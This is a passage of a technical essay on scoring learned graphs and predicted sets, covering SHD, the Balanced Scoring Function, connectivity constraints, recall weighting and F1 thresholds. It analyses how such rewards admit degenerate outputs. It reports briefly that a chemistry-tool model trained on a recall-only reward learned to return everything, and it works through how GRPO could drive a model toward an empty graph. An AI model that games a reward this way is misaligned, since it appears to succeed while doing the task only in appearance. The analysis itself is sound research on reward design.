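An empty graph can score well under both precision and structural Hamming distance (SHD). It predicts no edges, so its precision is zero divided by zero, and its score depends on the convention for that case. SHD is defined for an empty graph and penalizes a false edge as much as a missed one. Since most pairs of nodes have no edge, the empty graph gets a good score.

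SHD and precision also need different remedies. Setting undefined precision to 0 has no effect on SHD. Giving true edges more weight can correct SHD's bias but doesn't change precision, which ignores missed edges. SHD has the advantage that only the true graph gets the best possible score. A graph whose only edge is correct has a perfect precision of 1, but its SHD in this example is 9. SHD favours an empty graph only when an algorithm's confidence in its edges is too low.

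### The Balanced Scoring Function

Constantinou's solution is to give the edges and the gaps equal weight overall. Let a be the number of edges in the true graph and i the number of pairs without one, so that here a = 10 and i = 35. Each decision about a true edge counts 1/a, and each decision about a true gap counts 1/i. Correct decisions add to the score and wrong ones subtract from it. Halving the total keeps it between −1 and 1. With TN as the number of gaps that the learned graph correctly leaves empty and FN as the number of missed edges, the *Balanced Scoring Function* (BSF) is:

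BSF = ½ × (TP/a + TN/i − FP/i − FN/a)

Every true edge is either found or missed, so FN = a − TP. Every gap is either left empty or wrongly filled, so TN = i − FP. Substituting these gives a simpler form:

BSF = TP/a − FP/i

The score is recall minus the share of gaps that the algorithm wrongly filled. For the graphs in the table:

- Perfect: 10/10 − 0/35 = 1
- Partly correct: 7/10 − 5/35 ≈ 0.557
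- Empty: 0/10 − 0/35 = 0
- Fully connected: 10/10 − 35/35 = 0
- Most inaccurate: 0/10 − 35/35 = −1

The empty and fully connected graphs both score 0, and either can be produced without knowing anything about the variables. Strictly, the fully connected graph scores 0 only if its true edges point the right way. Constantinou gives half credit for a reversed edge, so a fully connected graph with half of its true edges reversed scores −0.25.

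He also applied the BSF to 373 graphs that 14 algorithms had learned from simulated data. Only one scored below 0, so the rest were at least as good as an empty graph by this measure. The BSF often ranked two graphs in a different order than the other measures did.

But the BSF can penalize false edges very little. Adding an edge raises the expected score whenever its probability of being correct is above a/(a + i), the share of pairs that have an edge in the true graph. This threshold is 0.22 in the ten-variable example, compared with 0.5 for SHD, and 0.01 for the chain of 200 variables. Suppose an algorithm finds all 199 arrows in the chain and adds 1,000 false ones. Its BSF is 1 − 1,000/19,701, or about 0.95, although five out of six of its edges are wrong. Its SHD would be 1,000, about five times as bad as the empty graph's.

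Which measure is fairer depends on how much harm a false edge does. Someone who plans to test each edge in an experiment would waste most of the tests on false edges. Extra edges can also make a network unmanageable. In the COVID-19 study, one algorithm learned a graph with 98 edges, and the corresponding network of categorical variables would have needed almost four billion parameters. Constantinou recommends using the BSF alongside other measures, which is sensible because they treat false edges so differently.

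### Comparing with an equally large wrong graph

Jiralerspong and colleagues use another correction, which they take from earlier work by Kıcıman and colleagues. They divide a method's distance by the distance of a graph that has the same number of edges, all of them wrong. A lower ratio is better. If the learned graph has k edges, the ratio works out as follows:

- Errors in the learned graph = (k − TP) + (a − TP) = k + a − 2TP
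- Errors in the all-wrong graph = k + a
- Ratio = 1 − 2TP/(k + a)

The last term is the F1 score, so the ratio is 1 − F1. Jiralerspong and colleagues use the ratio and F1 as their two main measures, but they contain the same information. On the Child network, for example, their best method has an F1 of 0.63 and a ratio of 0.37.

For an empty graph, k and TP are both 0, so the ratio is 1, the worst possible value. GES found 21 of the 25 arrows but scored worse than the empty graph on normalised distance. Its ratio is much better, at 0.42. The correction therefore removes the advantage of returning an empty graph.

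The ratio does little to discourage returning too many edges. On the Child network, a graph with one correct edge and 100 false ones would score 0.98, slightly better than an empty graph. A fully connected graph with its 25 true edges pointing the right way would score 0.77. Several real methods scored 0.75 or 0.76, barely better than the fully connected graph.

*Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) uses a version of the ratio in which the all-wrong graph has 2e mistakes, where e is a number of edges. This matches the formula above only if the learned and true graphs have the same number of edges. If e is the number of edges in the true graph, an empty output scores 0.5 instead of 1, and it again beats every learned graph whose precision is below 0.5.

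Another approach is to keep SHD but compare each result with chance. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) generates a random graph with as many edges as the learned one and reports how often the random graph's SHD is at least as good. An algorithm can't benefit from returning an empty graph under this test, because the random graph would also be empty and the two would always tie. The paper's algorithm did substantially better than the random graphs.

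### From evaluation to training

All of these studies used SHD to judge finished graphs, and none trained a system to minimise it. Computing SHD requires the true graph, which is normally unknown outside simulations, so algorithms optimise something else. Many search for a graph that fits the data well without being too complicated.

NOTEARS, one of the algorithms in the Child comparison, minimises prediction error plus a penalty equal to λ times the total size of its edge weights. If λ is large enough, the minimum is reached by setting every weight to zero, which leaves an empty graph. Researchers usually try several values of λ and keep the best, which is a mild form of optimisation against whatever score they use to choose. On the Child network, NOTEARS had normalised distances of 0.086 to 0.1, while a value of λ that deleted every edge would have scored 0.0625. Anyone choosing λ by normalised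 distance would therefore have preferred the empty graph, though they would have rejected it if they had used F1 or the ratio.

A model can be trained directly on graph scores when its training examples include the true graphs. *CauSight* (2025) trains a model to produce a graph of the causal relations in an image. It uses GRPO with a reward that combines recall, precision and correct formatting, so it doesn't test what happens when a model trains on SHD.

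Whether training favours the empty graph probably depends on how good the model was to begin with. Suppose the reward is minus the normalised distance on the Child network, and a model returns three graphs with distances of 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10, and an empty graph at 0.0625. The average distance is about 0.078, so GRPO would push the model most strongly towards the empty graph. If most of the edges in each of the other three graphs had been correct, all three would have scored better than the empty graph, and training would have pushed the model away from it.

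## What does requiring a connected graph prevent, and what does it cost?

One way to rule out an empty graph is a *connectivity constraint*, which requires every node of the learned graph to be reachable from every other node, ignoring the direction of edges. A program can check this from the output alone, without knowing the true graph.

The constraint also sets a minimum number of edges. A graph with n nodes and no edges has n separate parts, called *components*. Each added edge joins at most two components, so connecting the whole graph takes at least n − 1 edges. A connected graph with exactly n − 1 edges is a *tree*, and removing any edge from a tree splits it in two.

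### How the constraint changes the best graph

Suppose a system must link four nodes, A, B, C and D. It gives the six possible edges these probabilities of being correct: AB 0.9, BC 0.8, AC 0.7, CD 0.2, BD 0.1 and AD 0.1. As with retrieved documents, a graph's expected precision is the average probability of its edges.

| Edges returned | Connected? | Expected number of correct edges | Expected precision |
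|---|---|---|---|
| AB | No | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AB, BC, AC | No | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| AB, BC, CD | Yes | 1.9 | 0.633 |
| AB, BC, AC, CD | Yes | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| All six | Yes | 2.8 | 0.467 |

The graph with only the edge AB has the highest expected precision, unless the scorer gives the empty graph a precision of 1. A connected graph must include at least one edge to D, and even the best of these, CD, is wrong four times out of five. The best tree is therefore AB, BC and CD, with an expected precision of 0.633.

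AC is now worth adding because its probability of 0.7 is above the tree's average, which the constraint lowered by forcing in a doubtful edge. The system adds AC, which raises the expected precision to 0.65.

The dilution helps here, since the expected number of correct edges rises from 0.9 to 2.6. But it happens only because D is hard to connect. If CD had a probability of 0.95, the best tree would average 0.883, and adding AC would lower that to 0.838. Better evidence about D would therefore lead the system to leave out AC, even though AC would be just as likely to be correct.

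### Learning a graph from similar signals

Algorithms that learn graphs without examples of true edges can also end up with an empty graph. *How to learn a graph from smooth signals* (Kalofolias, 2016) studies data in which each node has a series of measurements, such as daily temperatures at a weather station. Its method assumes that strongly linked nodes have similar measurements.

Let z be the squared distance between two nodes' measurements and w the non-negative weight of the edge between them. The basic objective is to minimise the sum of w × z over all pairs. Every edge between nodes with different measurements adds to the total, and no edge can reduce it, so setting every weight to 0 minimises the total. Like precision, this objective penalises edges that are in the graph but not edges that are missing.

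An earlier method by Dong and colleagues rules out the empty graph by fixing the total edge weight. Kalofolias shows that unless the objective also penalises large weights, all of the weight goes to the edge between the two most similar nodes. Similarly, a system can maximise a precision-based reward by returning only the safest item.

Kalofolias instead adds a term for each node's *degree*, the total weight of its edges. Counting each pair twice, as the paper does, the new objective is to minimise:

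2 × Σ(w × z) − α × Σ log(degree) + 2β × Σw²

The first and last sums run over pairs of nodes, and the middle one over nodes. As a node's degree approaches 0, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the objective goes to plus infinity. This *logarithmic barrier* ensures that every node has at least one edge. The last term penalizes large weights, which spreads the weight over more edges. β controls the strength of this effect.

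The barrier enforces only the *minimum-degree rule*, which requires every node to have an edge and is weaker than requiring a connected graph. Two separate pairs of nodes, each joined by an edge, satisfy it. Suppose z is 1 for AB and CD and 100 for every other pair, and β is 0. If the graph contains only AB and CD, each edge contributes 2w − 2α log w to the objective, which is lowest at w = α.

Adding an edge from A to C with a tiny weight ε increases the edge penalty by 200ε. It also raises two degrees from α to α + ε, but this lowers the barrier term by only about 2ε. The objective therefore rises, and the same is true for every other edge between the pairs. Because the objective is convex, any local minimum is also a global one, so the two disconnected pairs are the best possible graph.

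The same thing happened with real data when Kalofolias learned graphs linking 1,001 images of handwritten digits. At an average of six edges per node, the method with the barrier produced a graph with three components and no isolated nodes. Dong and colleagues' method produced 35 components, 22 of which were isolated nodes.

Isolated nodes matter when the graph is used to spread labels from a few known images to the rest, because an image in a component with no labelled images can't be classified. In another test, images of the digit 2 varied much more than images of the digit 1. Dong and colleagues' method failed to link many of the 2s unless the graph was fairly dense, while the barrier gave them edges even in very sparse graphs.

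The barrier didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Kalofolias compared the two methods on 12 combinations of graph and signal in simulated data. The method with the barrier had the higher F1 score in nine of them, by up to 0.158, and was at most 0.009 lower in the other three. Both methods used the parameter settings that scored best against the true graph.

### A barrier for the whole graph

To guarantee a connected graph, the barrier has to act on the graph as a whole. One way is to use the graph's *Laplacian*, a matrix with the nodes' degrees on the diagonal and minus the edge weights everywhere else. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of components. With edge weights of 1, two separate pairs have eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, while the chain A–B–C–D has eigenvalues 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41.

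The Laplacian of a connected graph has exactly one eigenvalue of 0. If the objective subtracts the logarithm of the product of the other eigenvalues, it goes to infinity as the graph gets close to disconnected.

In *Learning Extremal Graphical Structures in High Dimensions* (2021), Engelke, Lalancette and Volgushev tested a method by Röttger and colleagues that includes such a term. They were studying which extreme events tend to occur together, such as floods at different points along a river. Their statistical model exists only for connected graphs, and the method searches only among matrices with a single eigenvalue of 0. In simulations, the method didn't recover the true graphs well. This didn't surprise Engelke and colleagues, because it was designed to estimate the strength of dependence, not which edges exist.

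This kind of barrier can also produce a graph that is connected only by edges with very small weights. In the example with two distant pairs, suppose the objective is the sum of w × z minus the logarithm of the product. At the minimum, AB and CD each have a weight of about 1, and each of the four edges between the pairs has a weight of about 0.0025. Treating every positive weight as an edge leaves four doubtful edges in the graph, but deleting the very small weights splits it into two pairs again.

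### Forcing a Bayesian network to be connected

Evidence can spread through a Bayesian network only along its edges. In an example from Kitson and colleagues, the probability of shortness of breath is 0.9 for a patient with cancer and 0.05 for a patient without it. A learned graph with no path between the two variables would give both patients the same estimate.

*Learning Bayesian networks that enable full propagation of evidence* (Constantinou, 2020) presents SaiyanH, an algorithm that always returns a connected graph. The algorithm relies on what the paper calls the "controversial assumption" that the variables are dependent.

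1. **Choosing the initial edges.** SaiyanH scores each pair of variables by how much learning the value of one changes the probabilities of the other. Starting with an edge between every pair, it goes from the weakest edge to the strongest and removes an edge if its two ends share a neighbour to which both have stronger links. This can't disconnect the graph, since there is still a path through the shared neighbour. If the probabilities in the four-node example were these scores, the first phase would remove AD, BD and AC and leave the best tree, AB, BC and CD.
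2. **Choosing directions.** The algorithm tests how the link between two variables changes when a third is known, and uses the results to turn edges into arrows. For edges that remain undecided, it uses a measure of fit, and then the number of variables that an intervention would affect.
3. **Improving the graph.** SaiyanH adds, removes and reverses arrows to raise the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which rewards fit to the data and subtracts a penalty for each parameter. It considers only connected graphs without cycles.

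The penalty in the BIC explains why ordinary algorithms often return disconnected graphs when data are scarce. With N samples, the penalty is (log₂ N)/2 per parameter, or about 3.3 for 100 samples. If an arrow between two weakly related variables improves the fit by less than its penalty, the search removes it. SaiyanH has to keep the arrow if it is the only link between two parts of the graph. It can even keep an arrow that scores below 0.05, the minimum for adding arrows in its third phase, because its first phase has no minimum.

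Constantinou compared SaiyanH with 12 other algorithms on data simulated from six connected networks, with sample sizes from 100 to one million. With 100 samples from the 37-variable Alarm network, 11 of the other algorithms returned graphs with between 7 and 27 components. On the 109-variable Pathfinder network, the GS algorithm returned a graph with 100 components, so at least 91 variables had no edges. This nearly empty graph ranked highly on structural Hamming distance (SHD) but last on F1 and the Balanced Scoring Function (BSF).

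SaiyanH came fourth of the 13 algorithms overall. It was fourth on both F1 and the BSF, but tied for ninth on SHD. Its scores were worse than the best algorithm's by 8.1 percent on F1, 10.2 percent on the BSF and 19.5 percent on SHD.

SaiyanH ranked especially low on SHD when samples were smallest. Constantinou takes this as a sign that some of the forced edges are correct less often than the others. The CD example shows why this would happen, but Constantinou infers it from overall scores and doesn't report the precision of forced edges separately.

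SaiyanH was also among the best at matching the number of edges in the true graph. On the Property network, which has 27 variables and 31 edges, it never exceeded the true count by more than one. Part of this accuracy comes from requiring a connected graph, because any connected graph on 27 nodes has at least 26 edges. In sparse networks like this one, that requirement brings the edge count close to the true number even if the edges themselves are wrong.

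The three algorithms that ranked above SaiyanH don't require connectivity. Two of them, hill-climbing and a variant called TABU, still returned connected graphs for five of the six networks when they had a million samples. The constraint therefore matters most when data are scarce, which is also when the forced edges are least reliable. The constraint's exact effect on accuracy is unclear, because SaiyanH was compared with algorithms that differ from it in many ways, not with a version of itself without the constraint.

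### Choosing the sparsest connected graph

Engelke and colleagues use a simpler approach. Their algorithm penalizes edges, and varying the penalty produces a series of graphs from dense to sparse. They pick one using a standard statistical criterion. If that graph is disconnected, they suggest lowering the penalty until the graph becomes connected, which gives the sparsest connected graph in the series.

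They used simulated graphs with 50 nodes to measure how much requiring a connected graph lowers the F1 score. For each dataset, they divided the best F1 score among the connected graphs in the series by the best F1 score in the whole series. A ratio of 1 means that requiring connectivity did not lower the best score. The table shows the average ratio over 100 datasets. The effective sample size is the number of extreme observations per variable.

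| Extreme observations per variable | True graph is a tree | True graph is denser |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.862 | 0.996 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.996 |
| 250 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The loss is about 14 percent at worst, for trees with few data, and less than 1 percent for the denser graphs. Trees lose more because missing a single edge disconnects them. Suppose an algorithm finds 48 of a tree's 49 edges and no false ones, for an F1 score of 0.99. The same penalty applies to every edge, so lowering it enough to recover the last one may also let in false edges. With all 49 true edges and 15 false ones, F1 would fall to 0.87. A denser graph usually has other paths between its nodes, so it can lose an edge and stay connected.

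These ratios slightly understate how much the rule could worsen results in practice. They use the best of the connected graphs in each series, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true graph. The rule picks the sparsest connected graph, which may not be the best. The true graphs were also all connected, so the constraint never ruled out the true graph.

### Connectivity as part of a reward

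Connectivity can also be one part of a reward instead of a strict requirement. Suppose the reward for the four-node graph is (1 − v) × precision + v/c, where c is the number of components and v is the weight on connectivity. The best graph depends on v:

- Below about 0.23, it is AB alone.
- Between about 0.23 and 0.29, it is AB and BC, with D left out.
- Above about 0.29, it is the connected graph with four edges.

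If the scorer gives the empty graph a precision of 1, the empty graph scores highest until v reaches about 0.32. A connectivity reward that is too small therefore doesn't prevent this degenerate solution.

Requiring a connected graph excludes degenerate solutions only if something else fixes the set of nodes. The example so far assumes that the system must include all four. If it can choose its own nodes, it can return just A and B with an edge between them. That graph is connected and has a precision of 0.9, so it beats the connected four-node graph for any v below 1. A graph with one node and no edges is also connected, since n − 1 is 0 when n is 1.

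Language models that write out their reasoning as a graph choose their own nodes. In *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths and programming problems this way. Each node holds a reasoning step and lists the earlier steps it depends on. To discourage isolated lines of thought, one of the five graph rewards is 1/c, where c is the number of connected components in the graph.

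Under this formula, a model that writes a single node gets the full connectivity reward. It would also do well on most of the other graph rewards. Two of these measure whether a path leads from the start to the answer and what share of the nodes contributes to the answer. A single node satisfies both if the scorer counts a node as reachable from itself. One part of the formatting reward is an average over steps that combine or refine earlier ones. A one-node graph may have no such steps, in which case the average is 0/0 and its value depends on how the scorer handles division by zero.

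Liu and colleagues class the connectivity reward as a way to control length, and their results fit that description. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the reward and tested both versions on three sets of maths problems. With the reward, reasoning was on average 32 percent shorter on MATH500, 8 percent shorter on AMC23 and 37 percent shorter on AIME24, while accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. In structure learning, where the nodes are fixed, a connectivity constraint makes the output longer, but here it makes the output shorter because the model can also reduce the number of components by writing fewer steps.

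The model didn't collapse to one-node graphs. Its reasoning still averaged 1,260 in length on MATH500, the shortest of the three. The main protection is probably the reward for correct answers, which takes priority over the graph rewards. The training method, a variant of GRPO, compares graph rewards separately among correct and incorrect answers. An above-average graph can help only if the answer is correct, and a poor graph can hurt only if the answer is incorrect.

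For example, suppose two of four sampled answers are correct and their graph rewards are 1 and 0.6. The first gets a push of 0.5 for being correct plus 0.2 for its graph, and the second gets 0.5. Both incorrect answers get −0.5 or lower, however good their graphs are. A one-node graph therefore helps only if the answer is correct.

This priority seems to matter a lot. When Liu and colleagues replaced their variant with ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME24 fell from 46.67 percent to 32.5 percent, below the 40 percent the model scored before reinforcement learning. The test covers all five graph rewards together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from connectivity.

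### Roads and blood vessels

Connectivity can also be part of a measure that compares the output with the true graph. Ventura, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Deep Learning for Network Topology Extraction*, developed a system that traces networks of roads in aerial photos and of blood vessels in retinal images. They usually care more about whether two points are connected than about exactly which pixels a road or vessel covers.

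The evaluation scores the traced network with an F-measure that replaces recall with connectivity, the share of true segments that the system traces without a break. A segment is a stretch of road or vessel between two neighbouring junctions. For each segment, the scorer finds the points on the traced network nearest to the two junctions, then the shortest path between those points along the network. The segment counts as connected if its true length divided by the path's length is above 0.8, which rules out long detours.

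Unlike recall, this measure depends on where the missing pixels are. Suppose a network has 100 segments of 100 pixels each, and the system misses 100 pixels. Recall is 0.99 wherever they are. If they all belong to one segment, connectivity is also 0.99. But if each segment has a one-pixel gap and there are no short detours, connectivity is 0.

The choice of measure changed the ranking on retinal images. The table gives percentages for the system and an existing method, DRIU, at two of its settings.

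| Method | Precision | Recall | Connectivity | F with recall | F with connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIU, stricter setting | 97.3 | 84.7 | 67.7 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
| DRIU, best setting for F with recall | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.0 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| Ventura and colleagues | 86.1 | 94.1 | 84.9 | 89.8 | 85.5 |

DRIU's stricter setting has the highest precision but breaks almost a third of the segments. The new system has the lowest precision and the highest connectivity, and it ranks first only on the measure that includes connectivity.

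The connectivity measure could also have a degenerate solution. The published definition sets no limit on how far the nearest traced points can be from the junctions. If the system traced only one short, correct piece of vessel, the scorer would match every junction to a point on that piece. The paths between those points would be very short, so every ratio would be above 0.8, and both precision and connectivity would be perfect. The scoring code may include a distance limit, in which case a short piece would count for at most a few segments and the measure would work much like recall.

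### True graphs with separate parts

A connectivity constraint rules out the true graph if that graph is disconnected. If the true graph has c components, every connected graph on the same nodes contains at least c − 1 false edges, because no true edge joins two components.

Requiring a connected graph lowers precision only slightly when the true graph has just two large components. But if 100 nodes form 50 separate pairs, a connected graph with all 50 true edges would need at least 49 false ones, so its precision could be no higher than about 0.51. The minimum-degree rule would not force any false edges in this case, though it would if some nodes had no true edges.

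Engelke and colleagues found a plausible case of a truly disconnected graph in 50 years of data from 31 river stations in the upper Danube basin. The graph their criterion selected contains almost all of the links along which water flows between stations, but it leaves five stations separate from the rest. These are the only stations north of the Danube, and rain over the Alps doesn't feed the rivers there, so their floods may be independent of floods elsewhere. The connected graphs in the same series are much denser, so requiring a connected graph would hide this possible separation and add many other edges.

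Some roads in an aerial photo may not connect to the others. Ventura and colleagues therefore let their system start again at a new point once it has finished tracing one part of the network. The new point must be far enough from the parts already traced and likely enough to be a road. Constantinou warns that SaiyanH is unsuitable for finding out whether variables are dependent, since it assumes that they are.

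Even when the true graph is connected, the constraint doesn't guarantee high recall. If the true graph is the chain A–B–C–D, the chain C–A–D–B is also connected but contains no true edges. A tree with only true edges can also miss most of the true graph's edges. For the six networks in the SaiyanH study, the highest recall a tree can reach ranges from 88 percent for Asia, which has 8 nodes and 8 edges, to 53 percent for Sports, which has 9 nodes and 15 edges. For a graph with 100 nodes and 1,000 edges, the limit is 9.9 percent.

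Under a precision-only reward, a system has no reason to go beyond such a tree, even if it is certain of all 1,000 edges.

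## How does a recall term change the best output, and how much weight does it need?

With a recall term, the reward also grows with the share of correct items that the output covers, so a system can gain by adding items beyond the safest one. A designer can add recall to precision with a fixed weight or combine the two in an F-measure, such as F1. If the fixed weight is too small, an empty output can still get the highest reward. An F-measure gives an empty output a score of 0 whenever there are correct items to find.

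### Adding recall with a fixed weight

The simplest reward with a recall term is precision + λ × recall, where λ is the weight on recall. The table uses the six candidates from the retrieval example, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and assumes that no correct items exist outside the list. It uses the expected number of correct items, 3.85, as the actual number. An empty output gets a precision of 1. The figures are illustrative arithmetic, not results from a trained system.

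| Items returned | Precision | Recall | Precision + 0.1 × recall | Precision + 0.5 × recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.247 | 0.975 | 1.073 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.481 | 0.973 | 1.165 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.883 | 0.688 | 0.952 | 1.227 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 0.813 | 0.844 | 0.897 | **1.235** | **0.828** |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.948 | 0.825 | 1.204 | 0.825 |
| 6 | 0.642 | 1 | 0.742 | 1.142 | 0.782 |

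The empty output remains the best until λ passes about 0.16, so a λ of 0.1 is too small to change the result. The best output then has two items, and it grows to three at about 0.20, four at 0.45, five at 0.79 and all six at 1.70, so with λ at 0.5 it has four items.

Scoring the empty output as 0 doesn't make a small weight effective. The single safest item then wins until λ reaches about 0.11.

The weight also has to suit the query. An output with precision P and recall R beats an empty output with a reward of 1 only if λ exceeds (1 − P)/R. If a harder query has the same list with every probability halved, each output has half the precision and the same recall, and the empty output scores highest until λ reaches about 0.67. With λ at 0.5, the system would return four items for the easy query and nothing for the hard one, although the hard query's best candidate has an almost 50% chance of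 being correct.

A large λ can reward returning every document. *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, a section of a 2008 textbook, points out that a search engine can always get a recall of 1 this way, so it can always get an ordinary average of precision and recall of at least 50 percent. Ranking by that average is the same as setting λ to 1. At that weight, returning every document scores just over 1 and returning nothing scores exactly 1. A search with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.3 scores 0.9, which is worse than both.

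### Why an F-measure gives an empty output zero

If the system returns k items and N correct items exist, the harmonic mean F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2TP / (k + N)

An empty output scores 0 whenever N is above 0, however small the weight on recall, unless that weight is exactly 0. The general F-measure is 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R), where α is the weight on precision and 1 − α is the weight on recall. As recall approaches 0, the term (1 − α)/R grows without limit, so the score falls to 0.

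The formula also limits the score for returning everything. In the textbook's example, one document in 10,000 is relevant, and returning the whole collection scores 0.02 percent with the harmonic mean, compared with 50 percent with an ordinary average.

For the six candidates, F1 is highest with four items, at about 0.83, though five items score almost the same. Treating 3.85 as fixed doesn't affect the choice. If the candidates are independent, averaging F1 over all 64 combinations of right and wrong gives 0.822 for four items and 0.814 for five.

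F1 can also be written as a weighted sum of precision and recall, as *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms* (2018) shows, but the weights depend on the system being scored. Since precision is TP/k and recall is TP/N, the count formula gives:

F1 = k/(k + N) × precision + N/(k + N) × recall

Recall has 79 percent of the weight when the system returns only its safest candidate and 49 percent when it returns four. When the output is empty, precision has no weight, so the zero-division convention no longer matters.

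The 2018 paper regards these shifting weights as a major conceptual weakness, arguing that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem and the user, not on the method under evaluation. That is a good objection to using F1 to compare finished systems. But in a reward, the shift is useful because it puts the most weight on recall when the output is shortest.

This protection depends on computing F1 separately for each query. NIST's lecture slide *Unranked Recall/Precision* describes a hypothetical system that can tell easy queries from hard ones. It returns one document for each easy query and 20,000 for each hard one, and its precision and recall both average about 0.5. Suppose every query has 200 relevant documents, half of the queries are easy, and the system finds all 200 on the hard ones. F1 computed from the two averages is about 0.5, while the average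 of the per-query F1 scores is about 0.015.

### What beta controls

The usual way to set the balance is with a number called β:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Sakai, in *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, explains β in the Fβ score as the number of times more importance a user attaches to recall than to precision. More exactly, when recall is β times precision, an equal small gain in either raises the score by the same amount. With β at 2, this is true at a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, note that the score equals precision when β is 0 and approaches recall as β goes to infinity.

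On the six candidates, the output with the highest F-beta contains three items when β is 0.5 and all six when β is 2. The best output is never empty as long as β is above 0, but it contains only one item when β is below about 0.12.

These settings seem to have the expected effect in trained models. *VIEScore2* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model that locates faults in generated images, and reports that a higher β favours recall and a lower one favours precision. With β at 1, F1 on the development data rose from 0.445 to 0.464 after GRPO.

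The rest of the reward also affects how many answers a model gives. *A²Search* (2025) trains a model on questions that may have several valid answers and varies how strongly an imperfect F1 lowers the reward. At a strength of 0.8, the model gave close to one answer per question, while at 0.2 it learned to list many. The training data favored short outputs because more than half of the questions had only one valid answer.

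### Half the best F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, if the probabilities are calibrated, the best output under F1 contains the items whose probability is at least half of the best achievable F1.

This follows from the count formula. If an output has k items, of which T are correct on average, its F1 is 2T/(k + N). Adding an item that is correct with probability p adds 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if the ratio of the two additions, 2p, is greater than the current F1, so the new item helps only if p is greater than F1/2.

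The six candidates follow this rule:

- With three items, F1 is 0.774 and half of it is 0.387. The fourth candidate's probability is 0.6, so the system adds it.
- With four items, F1 is 0.828 and half of it is 0.414. The fifth candidate's probability is 0.4, so the system stops.

Lipton and colleagues' proof also covers classifiers whose scores aren't probabilities. They divide the range of scores into narrow bands, fix the decision for every band except one, and compare F1 with that band marked positive and negative. Marking it positive is better when the ratio of positive to negative cases in the band is at least TP/(TP + FP + FN), the Jaccard index. For calibrated probabilities, this is equivalent to marking a case positive when its probability is at least half of F1.

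*Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (Chzhen, 2019) extends the rule to other values of β. With F-beta defined as above, the threshold is the best F-beta divided by 1 + β². For the six candidates, this threshold is 0.67 when β is 0.5 and 0.18 when β is 2.

Since F1 can't exceed 1, the probability threshold for including an item can't exceed 0.5. An F1 reward therefore favours including every item that is more likely right than wrong, which is too lenient for a task where false positives do serious harm. A threshold of 0.9 requires a β of at most 1/3, and at β = 1/3 it applies only to a system with a perfect score.

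The threshold also depends on the other items. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. The best output includes it if it is the most probable item in its batch. But if the batch contains many items with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the best output leaves the item out. The threshold under an F1 reward is therefore lowest when the system's candidates are weakest.

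Unlike F1, a fixed penalty of c for each wrong item sets the same threshold, c/(1 + c), for every query. Setting c to about 0.71 gives the same four candidates as F1, but the designer can't know this value without knowing the best F1.

Puthiya Parambath and colleagues turn this relationship into a training method. They show that a classifier can maximise an F-measure by minimising a weighted sum of its false positives and false negatives, if the weights are right. The right weights aren't known in advance, so they train classifiers with a range of weights and keep the one with the best F-measure. They also find that training an ordinary classifier and adjusting its threshold afterwards can give worse results. Lipton and colleagues' rule finds the best threshold for a given set of scores, but different training might produce better scores.

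### When the classifier has no information

The same rule gives F1 its own degenerate solution. Suppose a classifier can't distinguish between the items, so it gives each one the same probability, equal to the share of positives in the data. Lipton and colleagues prove that it maximises expected F1 by predicting that every item is positive.

With n items, the number of positives is bn. If the classifier marks c items as positive, bc of them are correct on average, and:

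Expected F1 = 2bc / (bn + c)

F1 rises with c until c = n, where it equals 2b/(1 + b). The threshold rule also selects every item, because the threshold is half of that value, b/(1 + b), which is below b. In Chzhen's example, every case is positive with probability one half. Accuracy is then the same whatever the classifier predicts, but the F1 threshold is one third, so the classifier with the best F1 marks every case as positive.

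If a classifier can't tell positive items from negative ones, every non-empty output has an expected precision of b, so a precision-only reward gives the same expected score for returning one item as for returning all of them. With F1, returning all of them has the highest expected score.

In the earlier fraud example, a detector that flags one of the 100 frauds and nothing else has an F1 of 2/101, or about 0.02. A detector that flags all 10,000 payments has the same F1, 200/10,100. The useful detector scores 0.53, so training has plenty of room to improve on either degenerate detector. But when the model can't do better, F1 rewards it for returning as much as possible.

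Choosing the threshold from limited data can produce the opposite error. Lipton and colleagues consider a classifier whose scores are random noise. If a fraction b of cases are positive, the highest-scoring item is positive with probability b. When it is, marking only that item may give a higher F1 on the training data than marking everything. This can happen when there are fewer than (1 − b)/b² examples, which is 9,900 if b is 1 percent and about a million if b is 0.1 percent.

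In simulations with a million examples each, as positive cases became rarer, the chosen thresholds shifted from marking nearly every example positive to marking almost none. Yet marking every example positive was the best choice in expectation in every simulation.

If the reward measures only recall, returning everything always gets the maximum score of 1, however much information the model has. According to *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model trained to use chemistry tools learned to do this under a recall-only reward.

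### Papers about platypuses

A classifier that marks everything as positive would normally stand out because its F1 would be very low. Lipton and colleagues show how averaging can hide the problem when a system assigns many labels.

Their task was to tag biomedical articles with subject terms from MeSH, a standard vocabulary of 26,853 terms, using only each article's title and abstract. They trained a linear regression model on the words in each text. To speed up training and reduce overfitting, they compressed the word data, which can erase very rare words. If an erased word was the only clue to a rare subject, the model has almost no information about that subject.

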